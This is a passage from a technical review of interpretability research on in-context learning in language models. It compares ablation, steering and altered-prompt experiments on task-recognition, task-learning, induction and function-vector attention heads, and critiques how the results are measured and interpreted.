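In the prompts that combine capitals with antonyms, demonstrations such as "France, big → Paris, small" come before a query like "Germany, quick →". Yang and colleagues scored heads at the final arrow, where the next word is the capital, and again after adding "Berlin," to the prompt so that the next word is the antonym. They then removed the heads chosen for one task and tested the model on the other.

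Removing the other task's TL heads had little effect on accuracy or the TR ratio, but removing its TR heads substantially reduced both, even though the capitals and the adjectives are entirely different words. This agrees with the finding that the two tasks' lists of TR heads overlap more than their lists of TL heads.

Yang and colleagues report removing the top 10% of antonym heads when testing capitals but only the top 3% of capital heads when testing antonyms, which complicates the comparison. In Llama3-8B that is about 102 heads against 31, and they do not explain the difference. The larger ablation makes the null result for TL heads more convincing, because losing even 102 heads did little harm. But removing 102 heads with large outputs could disrupt almost any task, so the result for TR heads is less convincing. The best evidence that the two tasks share TR heads is therefore the damage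 to antonyms after removing only 31 capital heads.

The null result for TL heads is also hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues do not describe testing capitals after removing the TL heads chosen for the capital task. If removing them also had little effect, the explanation would be that the TL score had not identified the important heads for these tasks, rather than that each task has its own important heads. The TL score was designed to compare a correct label with a few competitors, but here the competitors are all the other capitals or adjectives in the task, so its success on sentiment does not guarantee success on capitals.

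### What induction heads contribute

Removing induction heads affected Llama3-8B much as removing TR heads did. Accuracy fell sharply, mainly because the model stopped answering with labels. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that induction heads mainly serve task recognition.

Differences in depth cannot explain why removing induction heads causes different errors from removing TL heads. Among the top 3% in Llama3-8B, the average layer is 16.7 for induction heads and 16.9 for TL heads, compared with 26.2 for TR heads. Because the induction and TL groups have the same number of heads and nearly the same average depth, comparing them provides better evidence than a comparison with heads scattered at random.

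But many induction heads are also TR heads, and Yang and colleagues did not remove the two kinds separately. Because they defined induction heads loosely, their result shows the effect of removing heads that attend to labels, but not that these heads are useful only for recognition.

Crosbie and Shutova's experiments suggest that induction heads also help the model choose between labels. They identified the heads with a stricter test, based on attention in sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times. They then replaced the heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text. In their repetition task, the model had to label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar". In the word-pair tasks, it labelled pairs by category, such as a fruit with an animal or a piece of furniture with a profession.

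They measured forced-choice accuracy, which ignores answers outside the label set. Some of their results for Llama-3-8B, with 3% of heads altered, were:

| Task | Chance | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Induction attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, 10 demonstrations | 50% | 91.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 demonstrations | 50% | 99.4% | 69.4% | 98.3% | 82.2% |
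| Word pairs, four labels, 20 demonstrations | 25% | 78.3% | 40.8% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so depth does not explain the difference between them. On the repetition task, removing the induction heads left the model barely better than guessing. If these heads contributed only to task recognition, removing them should have caused almost no fall on this measure.

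One objection is that spotting "X H X H" requires noticing repeated letters, which is what induction heads do. Crosbie and Shutova altered the heads at every position, so the model may have failed to detect the pattern in the query. The last column helps to answer this because, for the letter tasks, they left attention between letters intact and blocked only attention to tokens that had followed earlier colons, labels and line breaks. At the final colon, the induction heads could no longer attend to the demonstration labels. Accuracy still fell from 91.3% to 58.7%, so attending to those labels evidently helped the model choose between them.

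A second model, InternLM2-20B, also lost accuracy, though usually less. Blocking the heads' attention lowered its accuracy more than removing the heads did. On the repetition task with ten demonstrations, accuracy was 72.5% with 3% of heads removed and 61.2% with their attention blocked. A head that cannot attend to its usual tokens still attends to others and adds its output to the hidden state, which may disrupt later layers more than an average output does.

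Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification. On SST-2, removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B eliminated the benefit of ten demonstrations and left accuracy slightly below the level with none. On SUBJ, removing these heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%.

Yin and Steinhardt, by contrast, found that removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads in all 12 of their models, which have 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The gap widened with model size. When they kept the top function-vector heads, removing the remaining induction heads from the larger models reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. When they kept the top induction heads instead, removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. The results held whether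 they replaced the removed heads' outputs with averages, zeros or the outputs of other heads.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, so heads that belong to both groups could have caused part of the damage they attribute to induction. This happened in Yin and Steinhardt's ablations when they did not exclude those heads. Their analysis of training also makes such overlap plausible. In the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from training, many heads that became function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000.

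The tasks also differ. In a task like giving antonyms, the right answer need not occur in the prompt, and when it doesn't, copying cannot produce it. In classification, every label normally occurs in the demonstrations. So induction heads could be important for choosing between "Foo" and "Bar" but contribute little to finding the opposite of "quick". Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's classification experiments with the function-vector heads protected would test this directly.

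*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies the exclusion method to models with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. It measures error in predicting ordinary text and F1, which scores agreement with the correct answer. These measures can show which kind of head matters more, but not whether a wrong answer was in the label set.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) provide evidence in *Overthinking the Truth* that some label-copying heads do carry a mapping. They gave models demonstrations in which all texts of a given class had the same wrong label. With many such demonstrations, models tended to give the query the wrong label for its class rather than choosing at random.

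Halawi and colleagues attribute part of this to "false induction heads", which attend to the demonstration labels that followed texts of the same class as the query. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the model's total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets. Removing them had a negligible effect when the demonstrations were correct.

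Accuracy in these experiments depends on how the labels score relative to one another, so a head that raised every label's score equally could not have produced the effect. The heads seem both to attend to demonstrations of the right class and to promote the labels in those demonstrations through their outputs, two jobs that the TR and TL lists are meant to separate.

The heads may still contribute on correct prompts, even though removing them there has a negligible effect. With correct labels, the prior mapping and the demonstrations support the same answer, so the model can lose one source of evidence without changing its answer. An ablation on correct prompts alone can therefore miss a head the model uses to learn from demonstrations, which is a reason for caution about every null result in the main experiment.

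Larger ablations produced a similar pattern. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, zeroing all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy on wrongly labelled prompts from 37.4% to 47.6%. Accuracy on correctly labelled prompts fell only from 65.5% to 64.5%. Zeroing the late MLPs instead raised accuracy on wrongly labelled prompts only to 38.0%, so the harmful copying depended mainly on late attention.

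Yang and colleagues suggest that their account reconciles reports that induction heads find the correct label with reports that they mislead the model. If the heads raise the scores of all the labels, they help correct and wrong labels alike. This does not explain Halawi and colleagues' result, because the heads they studied select a particular wrong label. The heads called "induction heads" more likely differ in how selectively they attend, with some supporting the whole label set and others the label of similar examples.

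A head that attends to a label may not promote it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* describes a head in layer 11 that lowers the logit of the correct answer on tasks that require following a rule. Almost all of this suppression comes from the demonstration labels, and the same head can help on a different task. Attention patterns alone therefore cannot show whether a head raises or lowers the correct answer's logit, let alone whether it is a task-recognition or task-learning head.

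### Three heads that carry a learned rule

Addition tasks offer a cleaner test of task learning, because an experimenter can change the rule without changing the kind of answer. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-8B-Instruct five demonstrations of adding a hidden number $k$, from 1 to 30, followed by a query number from 1 to 100. For example, if the demonstrations include 4 → 7 and 10 → 13, $k$ is 3 and the correct answer to a query of 20 is 23. The model answered correctly 87% of the time.

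To find the responsible heads, they first computed $\bar{a}_{h,k}$, the average output of each head $h$ over prompts with a given $k$. They then searched for weights $c_h$ between 0 and 1 such that adding the vector

$$v_k = \sum_h c_h \, \bar{a}_{h,k}$$

to a prompt without demonstrations made the model add $k$. A penalty on the total weight pushed most of the weights to zero. The search left 33 of the 1,024 heads. Adding their unweighted outputs gave an accuracy of 85%, almost as good as five real demonstrations. The 33 heads with the highest function-vector scores gave only 31%, although 13 heads were on both lists.

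Hu and colleagues suspected that many of the 33 heads mainly conveyed the format of the answer, for example, that it should be a number. They therefore replaced heads' contributions with averages over all values of $k$, which preserve the format but not the number to add. When they averaged 30 of the 33 heads and left only three specific to $k$, the injected vector gave 79%.

They then tested the three heads in ordinary prompts with five demonstrations. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over $k$ reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%. When they did the same to 20 random sets of three other heads from the 33, accuracy stayed at or above 86% in 95% of cases. This is strong evidence that a few heads can carry a mapping learned from demonstrations. The prior mapping cannot explain the result, because the model cannot tell from a query of 20 whether to add 3 or 17.

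The three heads are in layers 13 and 15. Averaging out $k$ in every significant head outside those two layers still left accuracy at 83%, and Hu and colleagues speculate that the heads in later layers mainly handle format. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that TL heads tend to be in earlier layers than TR heads. It is not a double dissociation, because Hu and colleagues did not show that removing the supposed format heads stops the model from answering with numbers but leaves its information about $k$ intact.

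The addition heads also differ from Yang and colleagues' description of a TL head in where they attend. Hu and colleagues examined the most important addition head in detail and found that it draws its information mainly from the answers in the demonstrations, not from the query. From each answer, it extracts the difference between that answer and its input. A head that attends to demonstration labels may therefore be learning the mapping from them.

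The heads also differ in what they output. An addition head's output encodes the number to add, which later components have to combine with the query. That output need not point towards the unembedding of the correct answer, so TSLA could miss the head.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a similar division of labour on off-by-one addition, where each demonstration gives the sum plus one. The model works out the ordinary sum and then infers the additional step from the demonstrations. "Function induction" heads carry that step, with help from two other groups of heads. The paper likens the function induction heads to false induction heads, although they carry over an operation from the demonstrations rather than a label.

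Hu and colleagues found three decisive heads for addition, whereas Yang and colleagues argue that many heads make additive contributions. They could both be right about their own tasks, because addition has one hidden quantity that a single vector can represent, while classification may use many pieces of evidence about a text. Hu and colleagues also removed only information about $k$, which is more selective than removing a head's whole output. Even addition did not depend entirely on the three heads, since accuracy was still 43% after the removal.

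### Adding the outputs back

Ablation tests whether a model needs certain heads. To test whether the heads' outputs are enough to produce an ability, an experimenter can add those outputs back while the model processes a prompt without demonstrations, which is called steering.

For each dataset, Yang and colleagues built vectors using Todd and colleagues' method for building function vectors. Each vector used 50 prompts and either the top 3% of TR heads, the top 3% of TL heads or random heads. They then gave the model a query without demonstrations and added one of these vectors to the final token's hidden state halfway through the model (layer 16 in Llama3-8B).

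In the three Llama models and Yi-34B, TR vectors improved classification much more than TL vectors. On Llama3-8B, TR vectors raised accuracy to the level of prompts with eight demonstrations. Including more TR heads in the vector helped up to about 7% of heads, while including more TL heads did not.

Yang and colleagues infer that models do badly without demonstrations because they fail to recognise the task. This is plausible, since a model given only a film review and "Sentiment:" may encode that the review is favourable but continue with a word other than "positive". Pushing it towards the label set lets it turn that information into a label.

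A TR vector is the same for every query in a dataset, so it cannot contain the answer to a particular query. If accuracy still rises well above chance, the model must be choosing between the labels in some other way, most likely through the prior mapping, because the steered prompt has no demonstrations. Steering therefore supports Pan and colleagues' broader view that recognition together with pre-trained knowledge can produce good accuracy. It also suggests that these datasets require little learning from demonstrations, and so are a weak test of how well TL heads support that learning.

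TL vectors may fail because averaging removes the part of a head's output that distinguishes the labels. This explanation is simpler than Yang and colleagues' proposal that task learning depends on task recognition. Suppose a TL head adds (2, −2) to the logits of "positive" and "negative" on favourable reviews, and (−2, 2) on unfavourable ones. The head favours the correct label on every prompt, but its average output over a balanced set of prompts has no effect on either logit. The addition vectors avoid this problem because each one comes from prompts with the same $k$, and the heads behind them represent the rule rather than the answer to one query.

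The two Qwen models are an exception, since TL vectors helped them as much as TR vectors did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models already recognising the tasks fairly well without demonstrations, with accuracy above 20%, which leaves less for TR vectors to improve. But a model that always answered with a label would score about 40% by guessing. Unless the Qwen models' accuracy was already close to that level, they must often have answered outside the label set, and TR vectors could still have helped a lot. Reporting the TR ratio and $F$ for each kind of vector would show whether TL vectors improved these models' choice of label or only made them answer with a label more often.

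Where the vector is added also limits what steering can show. The top TR heads in Llama3-8B are at layer 26 on average, but the vector is added at layer 16. Components that normally run before most of the TR heads can therefore respond to the heads' output. The experiment shows that the model can use this information, but not that the TR heads normally supply it in the same way.

### Steering written reviews

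The results reversed when Yang and colleagues asked the models to write a positive or negative film review within 30 words. This task has no fixed list of correct answers, so they scored heads using the words "positive" and "negative" as stand-ins for the labels. A language model from OpenAI then rated the reviews from 0 to 10. TL vectors improved the ratings more than TR or random vectors did.

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that when many answers are acceptable, recognising a small set of labels matters less and learning how a request maps to a suitable text matters more. They got similar results with book reviews from the SubjQA dataset, whose sentiment labels include "captivating", "anticlimactic" and "wrenching".

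However, the ratings do not isolate the mapping, because the grader considered both whether the text was a review and whether it had the requested sentiment. Sample outputs from Llama3-8B suggest that the first criterion mattered a great deal. Without steering, the model listed questions about the purpose of the review. With a TR vector it repeated the instruction, and with a TL vector it wrote a short, favourable review. Part of the improvement may come from recognising that the task is to write a review, which is task recognition as Pan and colleagues define it. Rating the two criteria separately would show how much.

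On the film reviews, steering lowered Yi-34B's average rating below its level without any vector. In the Qwen models, TL vectors raised the ratings above those for prompts with demonstrations, but that baseline was weak, because even the unsteered reviews scored higher than those written with demonstrations. Yang and colleagues found that the demonstrations sometimes led these models to write fluent reviews with the wrong sentiment.

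A sharper test would steer with the TL heads' output from a single prompt, or from prompts that all have the same correct label. If the outputs from unfavourable reviews made the model answer "negative" to a favourable review without changing the TR ratio, those outputs would be controlling the choice between labels. Steering with the TR heads' output in the same way should change how often the model answers with a label, but not which label it ranks highest.

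## Altering the prompt to disable recognition or learning

Before anyone looked for TR and TL heads, researchers studied the two functions by changing the demonstrations rather than the model. Altering the prompt removes some of the information the model could use. If the answers stay as good as before, the model did not need that information. Like ablations, these alterations have side effects, and they cannot show which heads use the information.

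### Five ways to alter the demonstrations

A model can use the label set, the mapping in the demonstrations and the prior mapping to answer the film-review query. The table shows how five alterations change the two demonstrations, one about a dull film and the other about a warm, funny one, and how each alteration should affect these three sources of information. The query, "I would happily watch it again", stays the same.

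| Alteration | Demonstrations | Label set | Demonstrated mapping | Prior mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | A coin toss gives each film "negative" or "positive" | Intact | Absent, on average | Intact |
| Abstract labels | Dull film "0", warm film "1" | Replaced | Intact, with new labels | Absent, if the digits carry no sentiment |
| Flipped labels | Dull film "positive", warm film "negative" | Intact | Reversed | Intact, but contradicts the demonstrations |
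| Scrambled texts | "ltea gof. hdTs jla ekn tarlo sfdp ethal Sentiment: negative", and the same for the warm film | Intact | Absent | Intact |
| No demonstrations | None, only the query | Absent | Absent | Intact |

With random labels or scrambled texts, a model can still answer "positive" from the prior mapping. With abstract labels, it has to learn from the demonstrations that favourable reviews get "1". With flipped labels, the prior mapping favours "positive" and the demonstrations favour "negative", so the answer shows which mapping had more influence.

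Abstract labels replace the original label set and remove the prior mapping attached to its words, but they do not disable recognition in Yang and colleagues' narrow sense. The model still has to recognise from the demonstrations that "0" and "1" are the allowed answers. Of the five alterations, only removing the demonstrations leaves the model without a label set to recognise.

### Random labels and the accuracy they preserve

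Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made random labels a standard test with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. They ran each model with a direct method, which compares the probabilities of the labels given the text, and a channel method, which compares the probabilities of the text given each label.

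Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the label set, the kind of text and the format, and that models make little use of how texts and labels are paired.

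Further alterations supported this view. Using random English words as labels lowered scores with the direct method by 5 to 16 points compared with using random labels from the correct set. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons. Demonstrations with only texts or only labels were about as bad as no demonstrations, or worse.

The result for random English words bears on whether recognition and learning can be controlled separately. Min and colleagues made the models choose among the task's labels, so answers outside the label set could not lower the scores. Replacing the labels in the prompt with random words, which hid the label set, still made the models choose less accurately. This suggests that recognition may help a model choose between labels, but the random words also introduced a competing label set, which may have caused some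 of the drop in accuracy.

Although the average drop was small, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news, and nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. Several models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

In 2023, Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters and up to 32 demonstrations. As models grew or saw more demonstrations, accuracy rose with abstract labels but stayed roughly flat with random ones.

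With eight demonstrations, small models did almost as well with random labels as with correct ones. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with random labels, and the smallest OPT model about 5 points above. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the correct natural ones. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they mainly tested models that learned only weakly from the pairs.

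Pan and colleagues used natural prompts, which described the task, for random labels, and minimal prompts without task information for abstract labels. The gap between the two conditions therefore includes the effect of the template as well as that of the labels. Running random labels with the minimal template too would separate the two effects.

### What probabilities add

Accuracy does not measure changes in confidence that leave the top label the same. Suppose the logit of "positive" is 3 higher than that of "negative" when the labels in the prompt are correct, but only 0.5 higher when they are random. Considering only these two labels, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.62, but the model still answers "positive".

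Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured both accuracy and the log likelihood of the correct label. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the prompt. When a model did better than guessing with correctly labelled demonstrations, switching to random labels almost always lowered the log likelihood.

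In LLaMA-2-70B, the drop was 0.51 on SST-2, 0.80 on the news-topic dataset AG News and 0.04 on the paraphrase-detection dataset MRPC. If these are natural logarithms, a drop of 0.51 means the probability of the correct label fell by about 40% in a typical case, because $e^{-0.51}$ is 0.60. In Falcon-7B, the drop on SST-2 was only 0.20.

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues found that random labels hurt performance so little. Min and colleagues did not measure probabilities, used only 16 demonstrations in their main comparison, tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and included some tasks on which the models did little better than guessing. Kossen and colleagues found that the effect of random labels grew with the number of demonstrations. Their results also contradict Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the gap between correct and random labels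 is insignificant in small models.

The later work refutes the claim that models ignore how demonstrations pair inputs with labels, but it doesn't refute the finding that models can stay accurate without correct pairings. Both hold because a model can use the demonstrated mapping to become more confident in an answer it would already tend to give based on its prior mapping.

When random labels lower the log likelihood, the loss of a useful mapping may be only part of the cause. Random labels are also evidence that the labels are unreliable, and a good learner should become less certain after seeing them. Kossen and colleagues found that Falcon models on SST-2 spread probability more evenly over the labels. An experimenter can compare the correct-label margin under random labels with the margin without demonstrations. A smaller margin under random labels would suggest that the random labels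 actively weaken the prior mapping.

### Labels that contradict the prior mapping or avoid it

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped an increasing share of the demonstration labels. They used 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test examples per dataset. They always scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed fully flipped demonstrations in a two-label task would score below 50%.

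The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models' accuracy changed much less and often stayed at or above chance. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the prior mapping emerges with scale.

Their figures also show that the prior mapping kept some influence. If text-davinci-002 had followed the flipped labels as well as it followed the correct ones, its accuracy would have been 9.7% instead of 22.5%. Kossen and colleagues found a similar limit in other models. Accuracy on the flipped mapping rose above chance, but the models remained less certain than with correct labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Small models also responded to flipped labels, contrary to Wei and colleagues' conclusion.

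The two studies apply partly different standards. Wei and colleagues count a prior as overridden when most answers follow the flipped labels, while Kossen and colleagues require the model to become as certain of the new mapping as of the old one. The second standard is more useful for testing heads because it allows for the possibility that some heads still promote "positive" for a favourable review even when others outweigh them and the model answers "negative".

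Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which should remove most of the help from the prior mapping. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, Google's 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models were near chance with these labels, but the 540-billion-parameter model was well above it. A small model may therefore fail a task-learning test because it lacked the ability before any ablation.

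Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, had mixed effects. It raised PaLM-8B's accuracy with unrelated labels by 9.6%, but made PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. When every label was flipped, the untuned models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the tuned models never fell below chance. These differences are a reason to test base and instruction-tuned versions separately. The models compared here date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may acquire each ability at different sizes.

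An unfamiliar task can remove the prior mapping more thoroughly than unfamiliar labels. Kossen and colleagues gave models private messages written by two of the paper's authors and asked who wrote each one. No model could have seen the messages in pre-training. All the models except the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B did better than guessing, which is strong evidence that they learned from the pairs. Heads that matter on this task but not on sentiment classification would be good candidates for task learning.

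### Do recognition and learning compete?

If the two functions use separate parts of a model, they might also develop separately. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tested how they develop by running saved checkpoints of 11 models, including six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 16 datasets, 16 demonstrations, and 16 checkpoints plus the final one. They measured task recognition, in Pan and colleagues' broad sense, by accuracy with random labels, and task learning by accuracy with abstract symbols.

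If $\Delta\text{TR}$ and $\Delta\text{TL}$ are the changes in these accuracies between two successive checkpoints, Wang and colleagues count competition when

$$\Delta\text{TR} \cdot \Delta\text{TL} < 0, \qquad |\Delta\text{TR}| > 0.01, \qquad |\Delta\text{TL}| > 0.01$$

so one accuracy must rise and the other fall, each by more than one percentage point. The intensity of competition is the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise. A 4-point fall alongside a 2-point rise has an intensity of 2.

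Wang and colleagues found competition in every model they examined. It occurred in 9 of 16 intervals (56.25%) for MiniCPM-2B and in 37.5% for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. Models with more intense competition on average tended to have lower final accuracy with correct labels (correlation −0.591). Among the Pythia models, intensity generally fell as size increased. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to give each ability more of its own neurons, though they did not examine neurons or heads.

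Unrelated fluctuations could explain much of this competition. If the two accuracies rose and fell at random, they would move in opposite directions about half the time, or somewhat less often once the one-point threshold is applied. None of the three shares is clearly above that level. The shares also depend on the number of checkpoints. For Pythia-6.9B, the share rose from 12.5% with eight checkpoints to 53.12% with 32, while for MiniCPM-2B it fell from 62.5% to 37.5%. Comparing the shares with those from randomly shuffled changes would show how much competition to expect by chance.

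The correlation is also uncertain. A correlation across 11 models must reach about 0.60 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and one across eight models must reach about 0.71. Wang and colleagues changed "strong negative correlation" in the abstract to "negative correlation" for the version presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

Even a reliable trade-off could come from the tests themselves. Suppose the prior mapping gives the correct label on 80% of two-label queries, and following random demonstrations gives it on 50%. If a model follows the demonstrations on a share $w$ of queries and the prior mapping on the rest, its accuracy with random labels is

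$$0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w$$

As training raises $w$ from 0.1 to 0.5, this accuracy falls from 77% to 65%, although task recognition and the prior mapping are unchanged. Accuracy with abstract labels would probably rise, because the model relies more on the pairs. Learning would seem to suppress recognition, when the model had only given more weight to bad evidence. The same effect may help explain why random-label accuracy stayed flat as models grew in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

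Wang and colleagues also combined the probabilities from two checkpoints, one chosen for its accuracy with random labels and the other for its accuracy with abstract labels. Two Pythia-1B checkpoints together reached 56.25%, compared with 44.55% for Pythia-1B and 51.74% for Pythia-12B used normally. Two randomly chosen checkpoints already reached 52.66%, so most of the gain came from combining predictions and prompts, and only 3.6 points came from choosing the best checkpoints. The gain therefore need not mean that the pair recovered abilities that compete within one model.

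Competition between task recognition (TR) and task learning (TL) during training would be evidence that they don't develop independently. The finished model could still use separate heads for them, because two groups of heads could compete for capacity during training and end up with different functions. Nor would a lack of competition show that the heads are separate, since one group could improve at both abilities together. To connect the training results to heads, an experimenter would have to remove TR and TL heads at several checkpoints and test whether the effects of removing them become more selective during training.

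### Side effects and checks

Yang and colleagues scramble texts to disable task learning, for example turning "I like it" into "tkl iieI". Tokenisers usually represent common words with one or two tokens but split unfamiliar strings into more, so scrambling tends to lengthen the prompt and push the early labels further from the query. This could change how heads attend to those labels. The first check is to count the tokens and repeat the test with intact texts that have as many tokens as the scrambled ones.

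Scrambled text also looks unlike anything a model usually classifies. Min and colleagues' unrelated sentences are natural text but still provide no mapping. They lowered scores even relative to film reviews or other suitable texts with random labels, so losing the usual kind of text can lower scores separately from losing the mapping. A result that holds for scrambled reviews, unrelated sentences and ordinary reviews with random labels is more likely to concern the mapping itself.

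Some of the mapping may also survive scrambling, because length, punctuation and the letters themselves remain, and a capable model might recover a few words. An experimenter can test for this by combining scrambled texts with abstract labels and randomly reassigning the labels to classes for each prompt. Both mappings should then be missing, so forced-choice accuracy should fall to chance. A higher score would mean that the scrambled texts still carry usable information.

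Pan and colleagues found that models associate "0" with negative sentiment, so when they used digits as labels, they drew a new assignment for each prompt. Yang and colleagues always used "0" for "negative" and "1" for "positive", so part of the prior mapping may remain in their two film-review datasets. In RTE they used "0" for "true" and "1" for "false", the reverse of the usual programming convention, so the same digits may help the model on one dataset and hinder it on another.

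The simplest check is to run both label assignments and report their results separately. Kossen and colleagues did this with the letters A and B, and the models learned both assignments about equally well. An experimenter should also check which label the model gives a higher probability when the query is empty, since one digit may be more common in text regardless of the task. Using symbols such as "@" and "#" instead does not solve the problem, because Pan and colleagues found that models do worse with symbols than with numbers or letters.

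When labels are chosen at random from two equally likely options, each has a 50% chance of being correct. In a prompt with eight demonstrations, there is a 14% chance that at least six labels are correct and the same chance that at least six are wrong. About 29% of prompts would therefore contain fairly strong evidence for either the correct mapping or its reverse, even though random labels favor neither on average. Plotting accuracy against the number of correct labels would show whether the model responds to these chance mappings.

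Balanced assignment keeps the labels from correlating with the sentiment of the reviews. With four favourable and four unfavourable reviews, the experimenter can label two of each kind "positive" and two "negative". The order of the demonstrations should also vary. When Kossen and colleagues changed the mapping halfway through a prompt, models gave more weight to the demonstrations nearest the query, so a balanced prompt that ends with three correct labels may still favour the correct mapping.

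Drawing labels at random can also change which labels appear in the prompt. TREC has six labels, and eight independent draws include all six only about 11% of the time. A fall in the TR ratio might therefore come from missing labels rather than a missing mapping. Shuffling the existing labels among the demonstrations keeps the same labels in the same numbers, though some inputs may still get their correct labels by chance.

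When there are more than two labels, a model tested with flipped labels can give an answer that follows neither the prior mapping nor the demonstrations. For SNLI and CB, Yang and colleagues changed "true" to "maybe", "maybe" to "false" and "false" to "true". If the original label is "true", a model that follows the prior mapping should answer "true" and one that follows the demonstrations should answer "maybe". The answer "false" follows neither. Accuracy on the original labels alone counts both "maybe" and "false" as wrong, but scoring every answer against both mappings distinguishes them.

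The template can also reveal what an alteration is supposed to hide. The SNLI, CB and RTE prompts list the answer options in the query. When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with digits, they changed this list to match, which kept the prompt from containing two competing label sets. But the list would still show the model the label set if the demonstrations were removed. Experimenters can check for this effect by deleting the list, or can at least report these three datasets separately from the other four.

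A prompt without demonstrations is also much shorter and gives no example of the answer format. Replacing the labels with random English words gives a closer comparison, because it hides the original label set but keeps the texts, format and approximate length. If the model stops giving the original labels in both cases but chooses among them equally well when forced to, the likely cause is the missing label set. If its forced choices are much worse only without demonstrations, the missing texts or format probably matter too.

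## Combining ablation with altered prompts

If an altered prompt has already disabled a function, removing the heads that carry it should not reduce performance further. Removing heads that carry a different function should reduce performance as much as it does on normal prompts.

Yang and colleagues combined their ablations with three alterations: scrambled demonstration texts, digits in place of the label words, and flipped labels. They reasoned that if TR and TL heads are independent enough, removing the TL heads should have little effect when the texts are scrambled, because the scrambling has already disabled task learning. Similarly, removing the TR heads should matter less with digits, because the original label set is gone. The table gives their predictions and the results averaged over the seven datasets.

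| Prompt | Intact model | TR heads removed | TL heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | TR ratio of nearly 100% | Predicted: accuracy and TR ratio fall. Found: both fall sharply | Predicted: accuracy falls to chance, TR ratio holds. Found: accuracy falls by about 30%, TR ratio by about 10% |
| Scrambled texts | Task learning disabled; accuracy not stated | No explicit prediction. Found: severe damage, as on normal prompts | Predicted: little effect. Found: hardly any effect |
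| Digit labels | New label set; accuracy not stated | Predicted: a smaller effect than on normal prompts. Found: little effect | No explicit prediction. Found: about the same effect as on normal prompts |
| Flipped labels | Demonstrations contradict the prior mapping; accuracy not stated | Predicted: same effect as on normal prompts. Found: accuracy close to zero | Predicted: accuracy rises. Found: accuracy rises |

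The other five models gave similar results. When altering the prompt destroyed or reversed the mapping, removing their TL heads left accuracy unchanged or raised it.

Every prediction for the altered prompts was correct, but a correct prediction is good evidence only if the result could easily have been different, and that is much more true of some of the three alterations than of others.

### Scrambled texts and the floor

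In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues state that removing the TL heads has no effect on scrambled prompts and that this confirms functional independence. The argument compares the damage on two kinds of prompt, and an interaction puts a number on the comparison. If $A$ is accuracy and $-H$ marks a model without a group of heads $H$, the interaction is

$$I = \big(A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{normal},-H}\big) - \big(A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{altered},-H}\big)$$

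$I$ is the drop in accuracy that ablation causes on normal prompts minus the drop it causes on altered ones. Suppose removing the task-learning (TL) heads lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.40 on normal prompts and from 0.42 to 0.40 on scrambled ones. The drops are 0.30 and 0.02, so $I$ is 0.28, which suggests that the heads matter only when there is a mapping to learn.

But if chance is 0.40, the model had almost no accuracy left to lose on the scrambled prompts. Suppose that removing $H$ makes the model guess among the labels on both kinds of prompt, with accuracy $c$. Then

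$$I = (A_{\text{normal}} - c) - (A_{\text{altered}} - c) = A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{altered}}$$

The interaction of 0.28 is just the harm that scrambling did to the intact model, 0.70 minus 0.42. Any group of heads whose removal makes the model guess would give the same value, including a large random group.

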